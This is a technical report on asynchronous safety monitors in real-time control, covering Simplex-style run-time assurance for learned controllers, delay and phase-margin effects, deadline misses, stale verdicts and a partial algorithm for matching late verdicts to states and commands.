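# Asynchronous safety monitors in real-time control: why a controller cannot wait for every verdict

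## The control loop, the learned controller and the monitor

An asynchronous safety monitor is a program that judges whether a machine is operating safely while its controller keeps sending commands. Engineers pair monitors with controllers that nobody has been able to prove safe, especially neural networks that steer robots, aircraft and vehicles. Such a controller must send a command every few milliseconds, but a monitor that runs elaborate checks may need much longer. The designer can make the controller wait for each judgement or let it send commands before the monitor has judged them. Either choice can make the machine's motion jerky or cause a safety intervention at the wrong moment.

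### The digital control loop

A computer controls a machine by repeating a short cycle. It measures the machine's state, computes a command and sends the command to the actuators (the motors, brakes or valves that move things). In *Computer Control*, Wittenmark, Åström and Årzén divide the equipment into a sampler that turns a continuous measurement into a number, a computer with a clock, and a converter with a hold circuit that turns the computed number back into a physical signal. The machine needs an input at every instant, but the computer supplies one only at intervals, so the hold circuit fills the gaps. The most common type, the zero-order hold, keeps the last command constant until the next one arrives, so the machine's input changes in steps.

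The control period is the fixed time between two commands, for example 20 ms at 50 commands a second. A designer cannot freely lengthen it, because a controller tuned for one period may fail at another. Wittenmark and colleagues simulate the servo that positions the arm of a disk drive, and measure the period in units of the servo's response time. At 0.3 units, the digital controller behaves almost like the continuous one it approximates. At 1.4 units, the same control law makes the arm unstable, although a different law designed for that period works well.

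A deadline is the latest moment at which a computation may finish. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) follows the usual convention that a repeating task must finish by the end of its period. Latency is the time from a cause to its effect in the loop, such as from a measurement to the command computed from it, and jitter is the variation in a delay from one cycle to the next. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) used a small neural network to balance a Furuta pendulum, a rod that swings freely at the end of a rotating arm, with a control period and deadline of 4 ms. Across 10,000 samples, the round trip to the network took between 0.29 and 3.98 ms. Every sample met the deadline, the slowest by about 0.02 ms, and the jitter was nearly as large as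 the period.

Jerk is the rate of change of the machine's acceleration, measured in metres per second cubed. A car that goes from steady speed to braking at 3 m/s² over half a second has a jerk of 6 m/s³ in magnitude; if the same change takes a tenth of a second, the jerk is 30 m/s³.

### Simplex and run-time assurance

A learned controller is a neural network trained to turn observations into commands, with no proof that it is safe. Some learned controllers compute one command at a time. Others compute a short sequence of future commands at once, called an action chunk, so the machine has commands to execute while the network computes the next chunk.

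The standard way to use such a controller on a machine that can hurt people is to surround it with simpler parts. This is called run-time assurance, and its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, switches between two controllers. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes the parts as functions that may run on one physical device or several.

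| Part | Receives | Sends |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller | Sensor observations | A proposed command |
| Monitor | The measured state and, in many designs, the proposed command | A verdict: safe, unsafe or not yet decidable |
| Backup controller | The measured state | A command from a simpler, trusted control law |
| Switch | Both commands and the verdict | One command to the actuators |

An intervention replaces the learned controller's command with a corrected command, the backup controller's command, or a stop. A shield is a monitor that uses a model of the system to identify and replace any command after which safety could no longer be guaranteed.

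The same arrangement works when a human replaces the learned controller. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g in May 2016. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. Its automatic ground-collision avoidance system detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

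"Safe" has a stricter meaning here than "nothing has gone wrong yet". A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has hit nothing, and no controller can save it. A state counts as safe only if some available control law, usually the backup controller, can keep the machine within its limits from then on. For a car that approaches an obstacle at speed *v*, at distance *d*, with a braking deceleration *a*, the condition is

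*v*² / (2*a*) ≤ *d*,

which means that the braking distance must fit into the space that is left. The pendulum's monitor has a similar test in four dimensions. From the two angles and their speeds it computes a single number, which is 0 at perfect balance and reaches 1 at the edge of the region from which the backup controller is known to recover. At 1 the backup controller takes over.

The switch also needs a rule for returning control to the learned controller. If it returns control as soon as the state is safe, the learned controller may immediately make the state unsafe again, causing rapid switching between the two controllers, known as chattering. The pendulum's switch therefore waits until the number has fallen below 0.1.

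Sha and colleagues developed Simplex to let factories and defence systems change their control software without stopping, not to work with neural networks. The usual protection was to run copies of one program on several computers and have them vote on the output, which led to what they called the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the old majority outvotes even a good improvement, and if they upgrade the majority, a bug brings down the system. Simplex instead let the new program control the machine as long as the machine itself stayed within bounds, with a trusted program ready to take over. At demonstrations, Sha and colleagues invited the audience to rewrite the software balancing a pendulum while it ran, and to put in bugs.

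Sha restated the idea in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", which Crenshaw (2008) summarises as switching between a high-assurance and a high-performance control subsystem. Sha (2008) later used the Boeing 777 as an example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. In that description, the 777 has a complex controller written for it and a second one derived from the control laws of the older 747, and the aircraft should stay within the range of flight that the second controller can handle.

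The network needs a guard because its safety is hard to establish beforehand, whether by testing or by proof. In commercial aviation, a developer has to show that safety constraints hold for any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours, far more hours than any test programme can fly. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, a paper on obstacle detection for cars, judge that the tools for verifying neural networks do not scale to the large networks in current driving software. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, add that for models that turn images and spoken instructions into actions, it is hard even to write down what a proof should establish.

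With a guard in place, the proof has to cover only the monitor, the backup controller and the switch, and it still holds after the network is retrained. According to Bansal and colleagues, such a proof assumes that any command that passes the check is safe, that the machine starts in a set of states from which the backup controller always has a safe command that keeps it in that set, and that the safety software is working under the conditions it was designed for. If all three hold, the system never sends an unsafe command. But the assumptions concern the machine's state at the moment of the check. If the verdict arrives later, it may be correct about a state the machine has since left, and then the proof no longer covers the command that the system sends.

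A safety monitor can cause problems even when it responds on time. In the predecessor of the design by Bansal and colleagues, the safety layer could respond only with a full stop, and its caution could slow the car even when the network had made no mistake. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that run-time assurance does not replace the need for some confidence in the main controller.

### Why the parts run apart, and where the delay comes from

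If the learned controller and the monitor shared one program, a crash in the controller would also stop the monitor. Sha and colleagues therefore gave them separate memory, and proposed giving the safety software higher priority on the processor so that a faulty program could not use up its computing time. Nesti and colleagues isolate more of the system. Their network runs under Linux, with large third-party libraries that give attackers many ways in and that their developers tuned for average speed rather than for the worst case. The monitor, the backup controller, the sensors and the actuators are in an isolated domain on the same chip. Sha went further and proposed putting the trusted part in a configurable circuit, where operating system faults cannot affect it.

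Two programs on separate computers are still not independent if both rely on one camera, because a camera fault can make both fail. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) lists shared sensors, power, processors, communication, timing and memory as things a safety case still has to examine.

Certification also favors this design. In Sha's example, an autopilot certified to the highest level of the aviation software standard takes its steering commands from a guidance system so complex that it can be certified only to a lower level. According to Bansal and colleagues, safety standards forbid the safety layer from using information from learned components that cannot be verified. *GURU* (2026) reports that the industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE are still developing their joint process standard for learned components in aviation.

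Hardware requirements also differ, because a large network needs a graphics processor and safety code needs a simple processor with predictable timing. Some monitors are themselves large models that interpret camera images, and any that do not fit on the machine have to run on a remote server.

This last case departs from classical Simplex, in which the monitor is the fast component. On the pendulum, computing the number that decides the verdict took less than 0.4 microseconds, and the monitor ran every 2 ms, twice in each control period. A check that fast doesn't need an asynchronous design. Lateness becomes a problem with monitors that simulate many possible futures, run a large network or communicate with the controller over a radio link.

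The round-trip delay is the time from taking the measurement that the monitor judges to the moment its verdict can change a command. It has six stages:

1. Sensing: the sensor completes the measurement and the computer processes it. The laser scanner on a rover that Nesti and colleagues also tested delivers ten scans a second, so the oldest points in a scan can be almost 100 ms old when the scan is complete.
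2. Transport: the data travel to the monitor. Between the two domains on the rover's chip, more than 99% of test messages made the trip there and back in 10 microseconds or less. A wireless network takes far longer.
3. Queueing: the data wait while the monitor finishes earlier work.
4. Judging: the monitor computes its verdict.
5. Return: the verdict travels back.
6. Actuation: the verdict waits for the next moment at which a command is due, and the switch acts on it.

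Each stage has its own jitter. One slow stage can make a verdict late, and a designer who wants a guaranteed limit has to add up the worst-case delays of all six.

### Blocking and asynchronous monitors

This report uses one example throughout, with invented figures. A vehicle drives along a straight road at a constant 15 m/s (54 km/h). Its learned controller has a control period of 20 ms. The monitor runs on a separate computer, with a round-trip delay of typically 120 ms and at worst 300 ms. The backup controller's only action is to brake fully, at 6 m/s².

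With a blocking monitor, the controller releases a command only after the verdict arrives. An asynchronous monitor runs in parallel while the controller keeps sending commands. The example below follows a single measurement through each, assuming a typical delay.

| Time | Blocking monitor | Asynchronous monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | The sensors measure the state; the learned controller and the monitor start work | The same |
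| 20 ms | The new command is ready, but the switch withholds it and the actuators hold the old one | The new command goes out |
| 40 to 100 ms | Four more command times pass with the old command in force | Four more commands go out, each from a newer measurement |
| 120 ms | The verdict takes effect: the command from 20 ms goes out, or the vehicle brakes | The verdict takes effect: the commands continue, or the vehicle brakes |

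A blocking controller sends no new command at five command times, while an asynchronous one sends five commands before the monitor returns its verdict on the measurement taken at 0 ms. At the worst-case delay of 300 ms, both counts rise to fourteen.

Both kinds are present in the early Simplex work. Sha describes a system that checks commands before release and rejects any that might lead to instability. He explains the principle with a sorting program that uses a blocking check with a limit on the wait. A fast, unproven routine sorts a list, and a simple check tests whether the order is correct. If the result is wrong or a timer runs out, a slow, proven routine sorts the list instead.

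The 1995 report describes an asynchronous design in which three computers watch one machine and one of them controls it. The other two sample the machine's state at their own rates, without a common clock, and can vote to remove the first from control. Sha and colleagues state that this happens within two of the longest sampling periods after a violation becomes detectable. With periods of 20 ms, the limit would be 40 ms. But the limit applies to a scheme in which every task finishes within its own period, so it does not cover a monitor that needs 120 ms to reach a verdict on a 20 ms cycle.

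The verdict age is the time since the measurement behind a verdict was taken, which is different from the time between verdicts. If the vehicle's monitor can process several measurements at once, it can return a verdict every 20 ms, each 120 ms old on arrival. If it takes a new measurement only after delivering the last verdict, the newest verdict is 120 ms old when it arrives and almost 240 ms old just before the next one replaces it.

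## What happens when the controller waits for the monitor

When every command waits for a verdict, the vehicle steers by a measurement at least 120 ms old, although its sensors have delivered newer ones. Feedback works by correcting errors soon after they appear, and a correction that comes late enough makes the error larger.

### How delay destabilises feedback

Suppose the vehicle weaves gently from side to side in its lane, and the controller steers against the offset it measures. A prompt correction opposes the weave. If the correction comes half a cycle late, the vehicle has already crossed to the other side, and the steering pushes it further out.

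Engineers express this lateness as phase, an angle in which 360° stands for one full swing. A delay *τ* turns the signal sin(*ωt*) into sin(*ωt* − *ωτ*), so

phase lost = *ω* × *τ*,

where *ω* is the frequency of the swing in radians per second, *τ* is the delay in seconds, and the result is in radians (one radian is about 57.3°). The same delay costs more phase on a fast swing than on a slow one.

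How much phase a loop can afford to lose depends on two of its properties. The crossover frequency is the frequency at which a disturbance that travels once round the loop, through sensor, controller, actuator and machine, comes back at its original size. Faster disturbances come back smaller and die out. Slower ones come back larger, which is useful as long as they oppose the original error. The phase margin is the extra lag that the loop can take at the crossover frequency before the returning signal reinforces the error. Dividing one by the other gives the largest constant delay that the loop tolerates:

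delay margin = phase margin / crossover frequency.

Suppose the example vehicle's steering loop has a crossover frequency of 6 rad/s, about one cycle per second, and a phase margin of 50°. The phase margin already includes the effect of sampling every 20 ms, but not the time needed to compute or judge a command. Dividing the phase margin in radians (0.873) by the crossover frequency gives a delay margin of 145 ms.

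A monitor that can work on several measurements at once can approve a command every 20 ms, each 120 ms late. This delay reduces the loop's phase margin by 6 rad/s × 0.12 s = 0.72 radians, or 41°, from 50° to 9°, which leaves the loop barely stable. In a standard second-order loop, the machine overshoots a new target by about 18% when the phase margin is 50°. At 9°, it overshoots by nearly 80%, and the swings take around six seconds to die down.

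A monitor that takes one measurement at a time adds more delay, because the loop stalls and a new command comes only every 120 ms. The hold circuit keeps the old command in force in between. A held command is fresh at the start of the interval and a full interval old at the end, so holding delays the signal by half the interval on average. That is 10 ms for a 20 ms period, which the 50° already accounts for, and 60 ms for a 120 ms period. The longer hold therefore adds 50 ms to the 120 ms, and the total of 170 ms exceeds the delay margin. The weave grows with every swing until the steering reaches its limits.

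| Arrangement | Delay in the steering loop | Phase lost | Phase margin left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous monitor, command released after 20 ms | 20 ms | 7° | 43° |
| Blocking monitor, a command every 20 ms | 120 ms | 41° | 9° |
| Blocking monitor, a command every 120 ms | 170 ms | 58° | None: unstable |

These figures use the typical delay. At the worst-case delay of 300 ms, even the loop that issues a command every 20 ms loses 103°. A single verdict that late only jolts the steering, but several in a row make the loop unstable for as long as they continue.

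The delay margin applies only to a constant delay, and a varying delay can sometimes destabilise a loop even if it never exceeds the margin. Crossover frequency and phase margin are also defined for linear controllers, whose response is proportional to the error, and a neural network's response usually isn't. For a learned controller, an engineer can estimate the delay margin by adding artificial delay in simulation until the vehicle starts to weave.

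### When a command misses its deadline

Many blocking monitors return most verdicts in time and a few too late. When a verdict is late, the command misses its deadline, but the actuator still needs an input. The two usual choices are to hold the last command or set the input to zero.

When a command is missing, the actuator can hold the last one or go to zero, and neither rule is always better. Suppose each command in a positioning loop removes half of the error when applied for one period. If the next command is missing and the actuator holds the last one, the held command removes the other half. With a second miss in a row, the machine overshoots by half the original error. With a third, it overshoots by the full original error, so the error never shrinks, and with a fourth, the error grows by half each time the pattern repeats. This loop therefore tolerates two consecutive misses under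 the hold rule. If the actuator goes to zero instead, the machine stays where it is until the next command, and no number of misses makes it unstable.

Holding the last command can work better when the machine is unstable by itself. Suppose its error doubles in every period without control, and a weak controller reduces the error only to 0.9 of its previous value. If the actuator goes to zero in every second period, the error is multiplied by 1.8 over each pair of periods, whereas holding the last command multiplies it by 0.7. Holding is also better for a robot arm that carries a load, because zero torque would drop the load. Schenato's 2009 paper *To Zero or to Hold Control Inputs with Lossy Links?* compared the two rules for control over unreliable networks and found examples in favour of each, even for machines with a single state variable.

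With one state variable, checking each permitted run of misses separately is enough. If the error shrinks after zero, one and two misses, it shrinks under any mixture of them. With several state variables, such as position, heading and speed, this no longer follows. One pattern of misses may shrink the position error but raise the speed error, another may do the reverse, and alternating between them can make both errors grow.

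Maggio, Hamann and colleagues give a test for this case in *Control-System Stability Under Consecutive Deadline Misses Constraints* (2020). For each permitted number of consecutive misses, they write the matrix that takes the machine's state from one successful command to the next. They compute the joint spectral radius of these matrices, which is the fastest average growth per step that any ordering of them can produce. If it is below one, the machine stays stable whatever order the misses come in. The result depends on the longest run of misses, so a system that misses one command in a hundred may be stable if the misses are evenly spaced but unstable if they are bunched together.

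A designer must also choose what to do with a late computation. The system can abort it and start again with a new measurement, or let it finish and skip the command times that pass in the meantime. Aborting keeps the information fresh and works well when overruns are rare, but a monitor that always needs 120 ms and restarts every 20 ms never delivers a verdict. Letting the computation finish produces the stalled loop described above. Queueing every measurement is worse than either. If the monitor takes them one at a time, each waits 100 ms longer than the one before, and the eleventh verdict arrives 1.1 seconds after its measurement. Some systems instead stop waiting after a timeout and send a default command.

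### The cost of checking every message

The Robot Operating System (ROS) is a common software platform on which a robot's programs exchange messages. The ROSMonitoring tool puts a monitor between those programs and passes each message to a separate program, the oracle, for a verdict. *ROSMonitoring 2.0* (Ghaffari Saadat, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) extended the tool to services, in which one program sends a request and waits for the answer. The monitor holds the request until the oracle approves it, calls the service, and then holds the answer until the oracle approves that too, so each exchange waits for two verdicts.

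This kind of checking can also block a system permanently. Some properties depend on the order of messages from several channels, so the monitor can hold messages until every channel has supplied at least one and then release the oldest. Ghaffari Saadat and colleagues warn that this can cause deadlock. If the monitor is waiting for a program's next message, and the program can't produce it until it receives a message the monitor is holding, both wait forever.

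Paltrinieri and Ferrando (2026), in *ROSMonitoring in Action*, added support for actions, which ROS uses for longer jobs such as driving to a place or moving an arm. An action involves a goal, progress reports and a result, and the monitor waits for a verdict on each message. To measure the overhead, they used a trivial job, computing a short Fibonacci sequence, and an oracle that approved everything without checking any property. They varied the number of client-server pairs (one program that sends goals and one that carries them out), the number of goals per pair and the length of the sequence. They ran each of the resulting 7,600 conditions five times with the monitor and five times without.

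The median slowdown was 6.52, and half of the conditions had slowdowns between 5.58 and 7.74. In the largest condition, 400 goals took 0.88 seconds without the monitor and 8.77 seconds with it. With a single client-server pair, the monitor added about 5 to 8 ms per action.

Paltrinieri and Ferrando caution against applying the ratio to real robot jobs. A Fibonacci goal finishes so quickly that the fixed work of intercepting, converting and forwarding messages makes up much of its running time. In the largest condition, a goal took about 2 ms without the monitor and 22 ms with it. An extra 20 ms would not be noticeable in a ten-second drive, but a real drive would send more progress reports, and the monitor would have to check each one.

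The 5 to 8 ms cover a whole action, which includes at least four checks in sequence, on the goal, its acceptance, the request for the result and the result itself. The average wait per check is therefore at most about 2 ms on that computer, which would fit into many control periods. However, an oracle that evaluated a real safety property would take longer than the one in the benchmark. The benchmark's client also sent its goals one after another, whereas a robot may pursue several at once, and they would then queue for the single connection to the oracle.

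### Why the worst case counts

When a controller waits for its monitor, the slowest check determines whether every command goes out on time. That check can take far longer than the median, which reflects the monitor's overall throughput. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) presents a Simplex system built for a wheeled delivery robot with a control period of 50 ms. The monitor predicts the robot's state a short way ahead and tests whether a backup controller could still recover from there. Over 81,749 decisions, the monitor took 0.0281 ms on average and 4.13 ms at most, about 147 times the average.

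The robot had time for even the slowest decision, since 4.13 ms is only 8% of its control period. With a period of 4 ms, like that of the pendulum that Nesti and colleagues balanced, the same monitor would still be very fast on average, but its slowest decision would miss the deadline.

The slowest observed case is also not a proven limit. The measurements cover 81,749 decisions, or about 68 minutes of driving at 50 ms per decision. When an event has not occurred in *n* independent trials, a common statistical rule puts the 95% upper bound on its probability at 3/*n*. For this robot that is about one decision in 27,000, so the measurements alone cannot exclude two or three missed deadlines an hour. Real delays are not independent either, because an operating system that interrupts one check may well interrupt the next, and consecutive misses are the dangerous ones. Jäger and colleagues call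 for a formal timing analysis to explain the gap between the average and the slowest case.

Proving a bound requires knowing the longest path through the program and everything else that can occupy the processor. That is realistic for a short calculation on a simple chip, but much harder for a large neural network on a graphics processor that other programs share.

### When the controller can afford to wait

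Many controllers do wait for their monitors, and with good reason. Let *T* be the control period, *C* the longest time from a measurement to the proposed command, and *M* the longest time the monitor adds, with transport, queueing and return included. If the monitor needs to see the proposed command, waiting causes no missed deadline as long as

*C* + *M* ≤ *T*.

The worst-case check has to fit into the slack of the period, *T* − *C*. If the monitor checks only the measured state, it can run at the same time as the controller, and the condition relaxes to max(*C*, *M*) ≤ *T*. A wait within the period still adds some phase lag, but usually little. In the example steering loop, a wait of 4.13 ms would add 1.4°.

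The usual way to satisfy the inequality is to do the expensive work beforehand. Jäger and colleagues spent about 100 minutes of computing on each backup controller, to map the states from which it can recover, and the robot only looks up the result while driving. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, do something similar for hazards that nobody can easily write down as a formula, such as spilling sweets from an open bag. During training, they estimate a value *V* for each state. It is the worst safety margin that the robot will meet from that state onwards if it acts as safely as it can:

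*V*(*s*) = min{ *ℓ*(*s*), max over *a* of *V*(*f*(*s*, *a*)) }.

Here *ℓ*(*s*) is the safety margin in state *s*, negative if a failure has already happened, and *f*(*s*, *a*) is the state that follows action *a*. If *V* is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does. On the robot, the task controller acts while *V* is positive, and a safety controller takes over otherwise. The robot has to evaluate *V* before it releases the command, so this is a blocking monitor, but the search through possible futures happened during training.

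A safety filter that uses camera images has to interpret them before it can check an action. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) timed a filter that takes its safety rule from a written instruction, such as one to avoid the wine bottle. Their simulated robot arm has a control period of 50 ms. Turning the images, the instruction and the arm's position into the network's internal representation takes about 42 ms. The networks that evaluate the action and propose a safe one take less than 0.5 ms each. If the filter simply switches to the safe action, the whole check takes about 43 ms, which fits within the control period.

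Switching in this way makes the arm jitter, so Tabbara and colleagues used a gentler method in their main experiments. The filter generates and evaluates up to 200 candidate actions, then picks the passing action closest to the original command. This takes about 220 ms, more than four periods. The simulator pauses while the filter works, so the delay did not affect the reported success rates, but a real arm would keep moving. With the faster method, the success rate fell from 52% to 33% in a task that involved stacking three blocks using camera images.

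Even 43 ms leaves less room than it seems to, because it is an average over 100 steps and the inequality must hold in the worst case. The controller that proposed the commands was also a simple hand-written program that took less than half a millisecond. A neural network in its place would have about 7 ms to run.

A check that does not fit into the period may still be harmless if the machine is slow. Let *D* be the longest delay of a command, *P* the time between commands while the loop waits, *m* the phase margin, *r* the part of it that the designer wants to keep in reserve, and *ω* the crossover frequency, with angles in radians. Waiting is then tolerable if

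*D* + (*P* − *T*)/2 ≤ (*m* − *r*)/*ω*.

For the steering loop with a reserve of 30°, the right-hand side is 58 ms, so the blocking monitor's 170 ms is far too long. A loop with the same margins and a tenth of the crossover frequency could tolerate a delay of 580 ms. With the same margins and a crossover frequency of 0.01 rad/s, a loop controlling the temperature of a large tank would have a delay margin of 87 seconds, so a delay that used up the steering loop's entire delay margin would barely affect it.

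Some commands can wait for a verdict because nothing gets worse in the meantime. Paltrinieri and Ferrando simulated a wheeled robot with an arm. Separate programs controlled the driving and the arm, and neither had information about what the other was doing. In one test, the robot was carrying a box when a request came to open the gripper. Without the monitor, the robot dropped the box. With it, the monitor held the request while checking it, then rejected it, and the robot drove on with the gripper closed. The delay was safe because the gripper stayed closed during the check, however long it took. Once the arm's program has accepted a goal, the monitor can't stop it by withholding messages and has to send a cancellation.

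Delaying a command to brake for an obstacle is different, because the danger grows during the delay. The claim that a controller cannot wait for its monitor is therefore true only when the machine is fast, the check takes long compared with the control period, and holding the old command is dangerous. A moving vehicle that relies on a large network to judge camera images meets all three conditions.

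### Running the monitor in parallel

The obvious remedy in such cases is to run the monitor while the machine acts. *VLA-Corrector* (Pan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) does this for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. One call to the main model used in the paper takes about 232 ms, so the model produces an action chunk of up to 50 actions per call, and the robot executes it without calling the model again. If someone moves the object in the meantime, the robot carries on with a plan that no longer fits.

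To detect such a mismatch, a small network predicts after each action how the encoded camera image should change over the next few steps. The monitor compares this prediction with the actual change and computes a score, which is 0 if the two changes point in the same direction and rises as they diverge. When the scores stay abnormal, the monitor discards the rest of the chunk and requests a new one from the model. It also steers the new chunk towards undoing the deviation, which adds about 11 ms to the call.

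Pan and colleagues report the monitor's computing time separately from the time the controller spends waiting for it. The computation takes 26.96 ms on average, most of it spent encoding the image, but adds 0.008 ms of waiting to the control loop. On a real arm that executes ten actions a second, they recorded no missed deadlines in 500 steps.

The 0.008 ms figure accurately measures the wait but does not show how soon the monitor can intervene. One odd image, perhaps from a reflection or a hand in front of the camera, should not make the robot abandon a good plan, so the monitor tracks abnormal scores with a counter. It keeps the last 15 scores and computes their median and their median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance of a score from the median. A score more than three deviations above the median is abnormal and raises the counter by one. A score less than two deviations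 above the median resets the counter to zero, and a score in between leaves it unchanged. The monitor interrupts when the counter reaches five, then cannot interrupt again for ten steps.

Pan and colleagues report that the old actions stop 400 ms after the first abnormal score, the minimum time that five abnormal scores span at ten actions a second. They calculated this figure from the control period and the trigger rule and did not measure it on the arm. The delay is longer if some scores fall between the two thresholds, because these prolong the count. The figure also excludes the wait for the first abnormal score, which needs an image taken several steps after the action it judges. Once the old actions have stopped, the guided call for new ones takes another 243 ms, so at least 640 ms pass between the first abnormal score and the first corrected movement.

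Whether that is slow depends on the alternative, such as real-time chunking, which requests a new chunk at fixed intervals while the old one is still running. The table gives the response intervals that Pan and colleagues calculated.

| Method | Calls to the model per 100 steps | Calculated response |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor with trigger rule | 3.8 | Old actions stop after about 400 ms |
| New chunk every 3 steps | 33.3 | New actions after 297 to 597 ms |
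| New chunk about every 26 steps | 3.8 | New actions after 297 to 2,937 ms |

With the same number of calls, the monitor avoids the waits of almost three seconds. Frequent replanning produces new actions sooner than the monitor, but needs nearly nine times as many calls.

A late interruption can still help. In trials where people moved the object or the target during a task, the monitor and its guided replanning raised the real arm's success rate from 40% to 68%. Much of the benefit seems to come from the guidance. In a simulation where computation overlapped with movement, interrupting and replanning without guidance succeeded in 62.4% of episodes, compared with 61.3% for a new chunk every 26 steps. That difference is within the statistical uncertainty. Adding guidance raised the success rate to 67.1%.

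The controller on this arm could have waited for the monitor, because the 27 ms check fits easily into the 100 ms control period and the next action is already in the queue. Running the monitor in parallel saves those 27 ms, but the trigger rule takes at least 400 ms either way. A faster processor would not shorten that delay, because the rule counts control periods. The arm therefore carries out at least four more actions between the first abnormal score and the interruption.

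## Matching a late verdict to the right state and command

A monitor that runs in parallel always evaluates a past state, so the switch must determine which state and command each verdict refers to and how old the verdict is.

### What an old "safe" certifies

Suppose the example vehicle is driving towards a stationary obstacle that its learned controller has missed. Each command time is called a tick. Ticks are 20 ms apart, and the vehicle travels 0.3 m between them. At tick 10 the obstacle is 20 m away. Full braking from 15 m/s takes 15² / (2 × 6) = 18.75 m, so the monitor classifies the measurement from tick 10 as safe. That verdict takes effect at tick 16.

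| Tick | Command sent | Distance to obstacle | Can the vehicle still stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Computed from measurement 9 | 20.0 m | Yes |
| 11 | From measurement 10 | 19.7 m | Yes |
| 12 | From measurement 11 | 19.4 m | Yes |
| 13 | From measurement 12 | 19.1 m | Yes |
| 14 | From measurement 13 | 18.8 m | Yes, with 5 cm to spare |
| 15 | From measurement 14 | 18.5 m | No |
| 16 | From measurement 15, as "safe" arrives for measurement 10 | 18.2 m | No |

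The verdict is correct about tick 10, but the controller has sent six commands since, and between ticks 14 and 15 the vehicle lost its last chance to stop. The first "unsafe" verdict, on measurement 15, arrives at tick 21.

If the monitor receives only the measured state, a "safe" verdict certifies that full braking at the moment of measurement would have kept the vehicle clear of the obstacle. If the monitor also receives the command computed from that measurement, the verdict can cover that command, sent at tick 11, but not the commands of ticks 12 to 15, which the controller computed later. A verdict on an action chunk can cover every command in the chunk, but only while the vehicle executes that chunk from the measured state and everything around it moves as the monitor's model predicts.

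An "unsafe" verdict also goes out of date. A pedestrian who stepped into the road at tick 10 may have stepped back by tick 16.

At tick 16 the verdict is 120 ms old, and the vehicle has travelled 1.8 m in that time. At the worst-case delay of 300 ms, it would have travelled 4.5 m. If the switch measured age from the verdict's arrival, a verdict that took 300 ms would have an age of zero when it arrived.

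### Synchronisation faults

Some mismatches arise before the monitor computes a verdict. Suppose the camera's distance reading takes 100 ms to reach the monitor, while the speed reading arrives almost at once. At tick 15, the monitor combines the current speed with the distance from tick 10 and calculates that the vehicle can stop within 20 m. If it labels the verdict with the time of the newer reading, the switch receives a "safe" for tick 15, when the true distance was 18.5 m. The monitor can avoid this by keeping a short history of speed readings and pairing each distance reading with the speed from the same moment.

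Combining readings from different times can also produce a state that never existed. Suppose a vehicle stops and then opens its door. A monitor that combines the last speed reading before the stop with the first door reading after it concludes that the vehicle was moving with its door open. *Precision, Recall, and Sensitivity of Monitoring Partially Synchronous Distributed Systems* (2016) analyses false alarms of this kind. They can occur when the system's clocks agree within some limit but the monitor takes no such limit into account. If the monitor uses a limit that differs from the real one, it can also miss violations.

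Verdicts can arrive out of order if the monitor checks several measurements at once, or if the network delays one message more than the next. Suppose the "unsafe" verdict on measurement 15 arrives at tick 21 and the vehicle brakes. The "safe" verdict on measurement 14 took 220 ms and arrives at tick 25. A switch that acts on the latest verdict to arrive then releases the brakes, although the vehicle is still too close to the obstacle. If the next "unsafe" verdict arrives 20 ms later, the passengers feel a jolt. If the monitor returns verdicts less often, the vehicle coasts for longer.

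A message may also never arrive. If the network drops the "unsafe" verdict on measurement 15, a switch that treats a missing verdict as approval carries on. Sorting the verdicts by timestamp does not help, because the ones that did arrive are in order. *Quantifying and Generalizing the CAP Theorem* (Lee, Bateni and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with an online bulletin board. Sally posts that her son is missing and later that he has turned up, and Joe replies that this is good news. A reader who receives Sally's first post and Joe's reply, but not her second post, concludes that Joe is glad the boy is missing. Numbering the messages consecutively would at least show that one is missing.

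A verdict's calculated age can be wrong when one computer timestamps the measurement and another calculates the age. If the camera's clock runs 100 ms ahead of the switch's clock, a verdict that is 120 ms old appears to be 20 ms old. If it runs 100 ms behind, the same verdict appears to be 220 ms old, and the switch may wrongly reject it. The simplest fix is to use one clock. The vehicle's own computer timestamps the measurement, the monitor copies the timestamp into its verdict, and the vehicle's computer calculates the age. If sensors have their own clocks, the engineer has to synchronise them. The Network Time Protocol, which most computers already use, is designed to keep clocks within a few milliseconds of universal time. A 5 ms error corresponds to 7.5 cm of travel at 15 m/s. If each clock can be wrong by up to *ε*, an age calculated from two clocks can be wrong by up to 2*ε*.

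When a learned controller works in action chunks, a verdict can also arrive after the controller has replaced the plan that was checked. At tick 10 the controller is following plan 7, which stays in the lane. At tick 13 it switches to plan 8, which pulls out around a parked van. The "safe" verdict that arrives at tick 16 is for plan 7, so it does not cover pulling out. A controller that replaces its plan every 100 ms would never receive a verdict on the plan it is executing, because each verdict takes 120 ms. If it replaces the plan every 500 ms, it executes the first 120 ms of each plan without a verdict, unless it submits the plan before starting it.

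### A matching algorithm

The following procedure deals with these faults. It applies to checks on a single state, or on a state together with a plan.

1. The vehicle's computer gives each measurement a sequence number and a timestamp from the moment the sensors took it. If a judgement combines several readings, the timestamp is that of the oldest.
2. The controller gives each plan an identifier and sends it to the monitor with the measurement.
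3. The monitor copies the sequence number, the timestamp and the plan's identifier into its verdict.
4. The switch remembers two verdicts: the "safe" with the highest sequence number and the "unsafe" with the highest sequence number. The answer "not yet decidable" changes neither.
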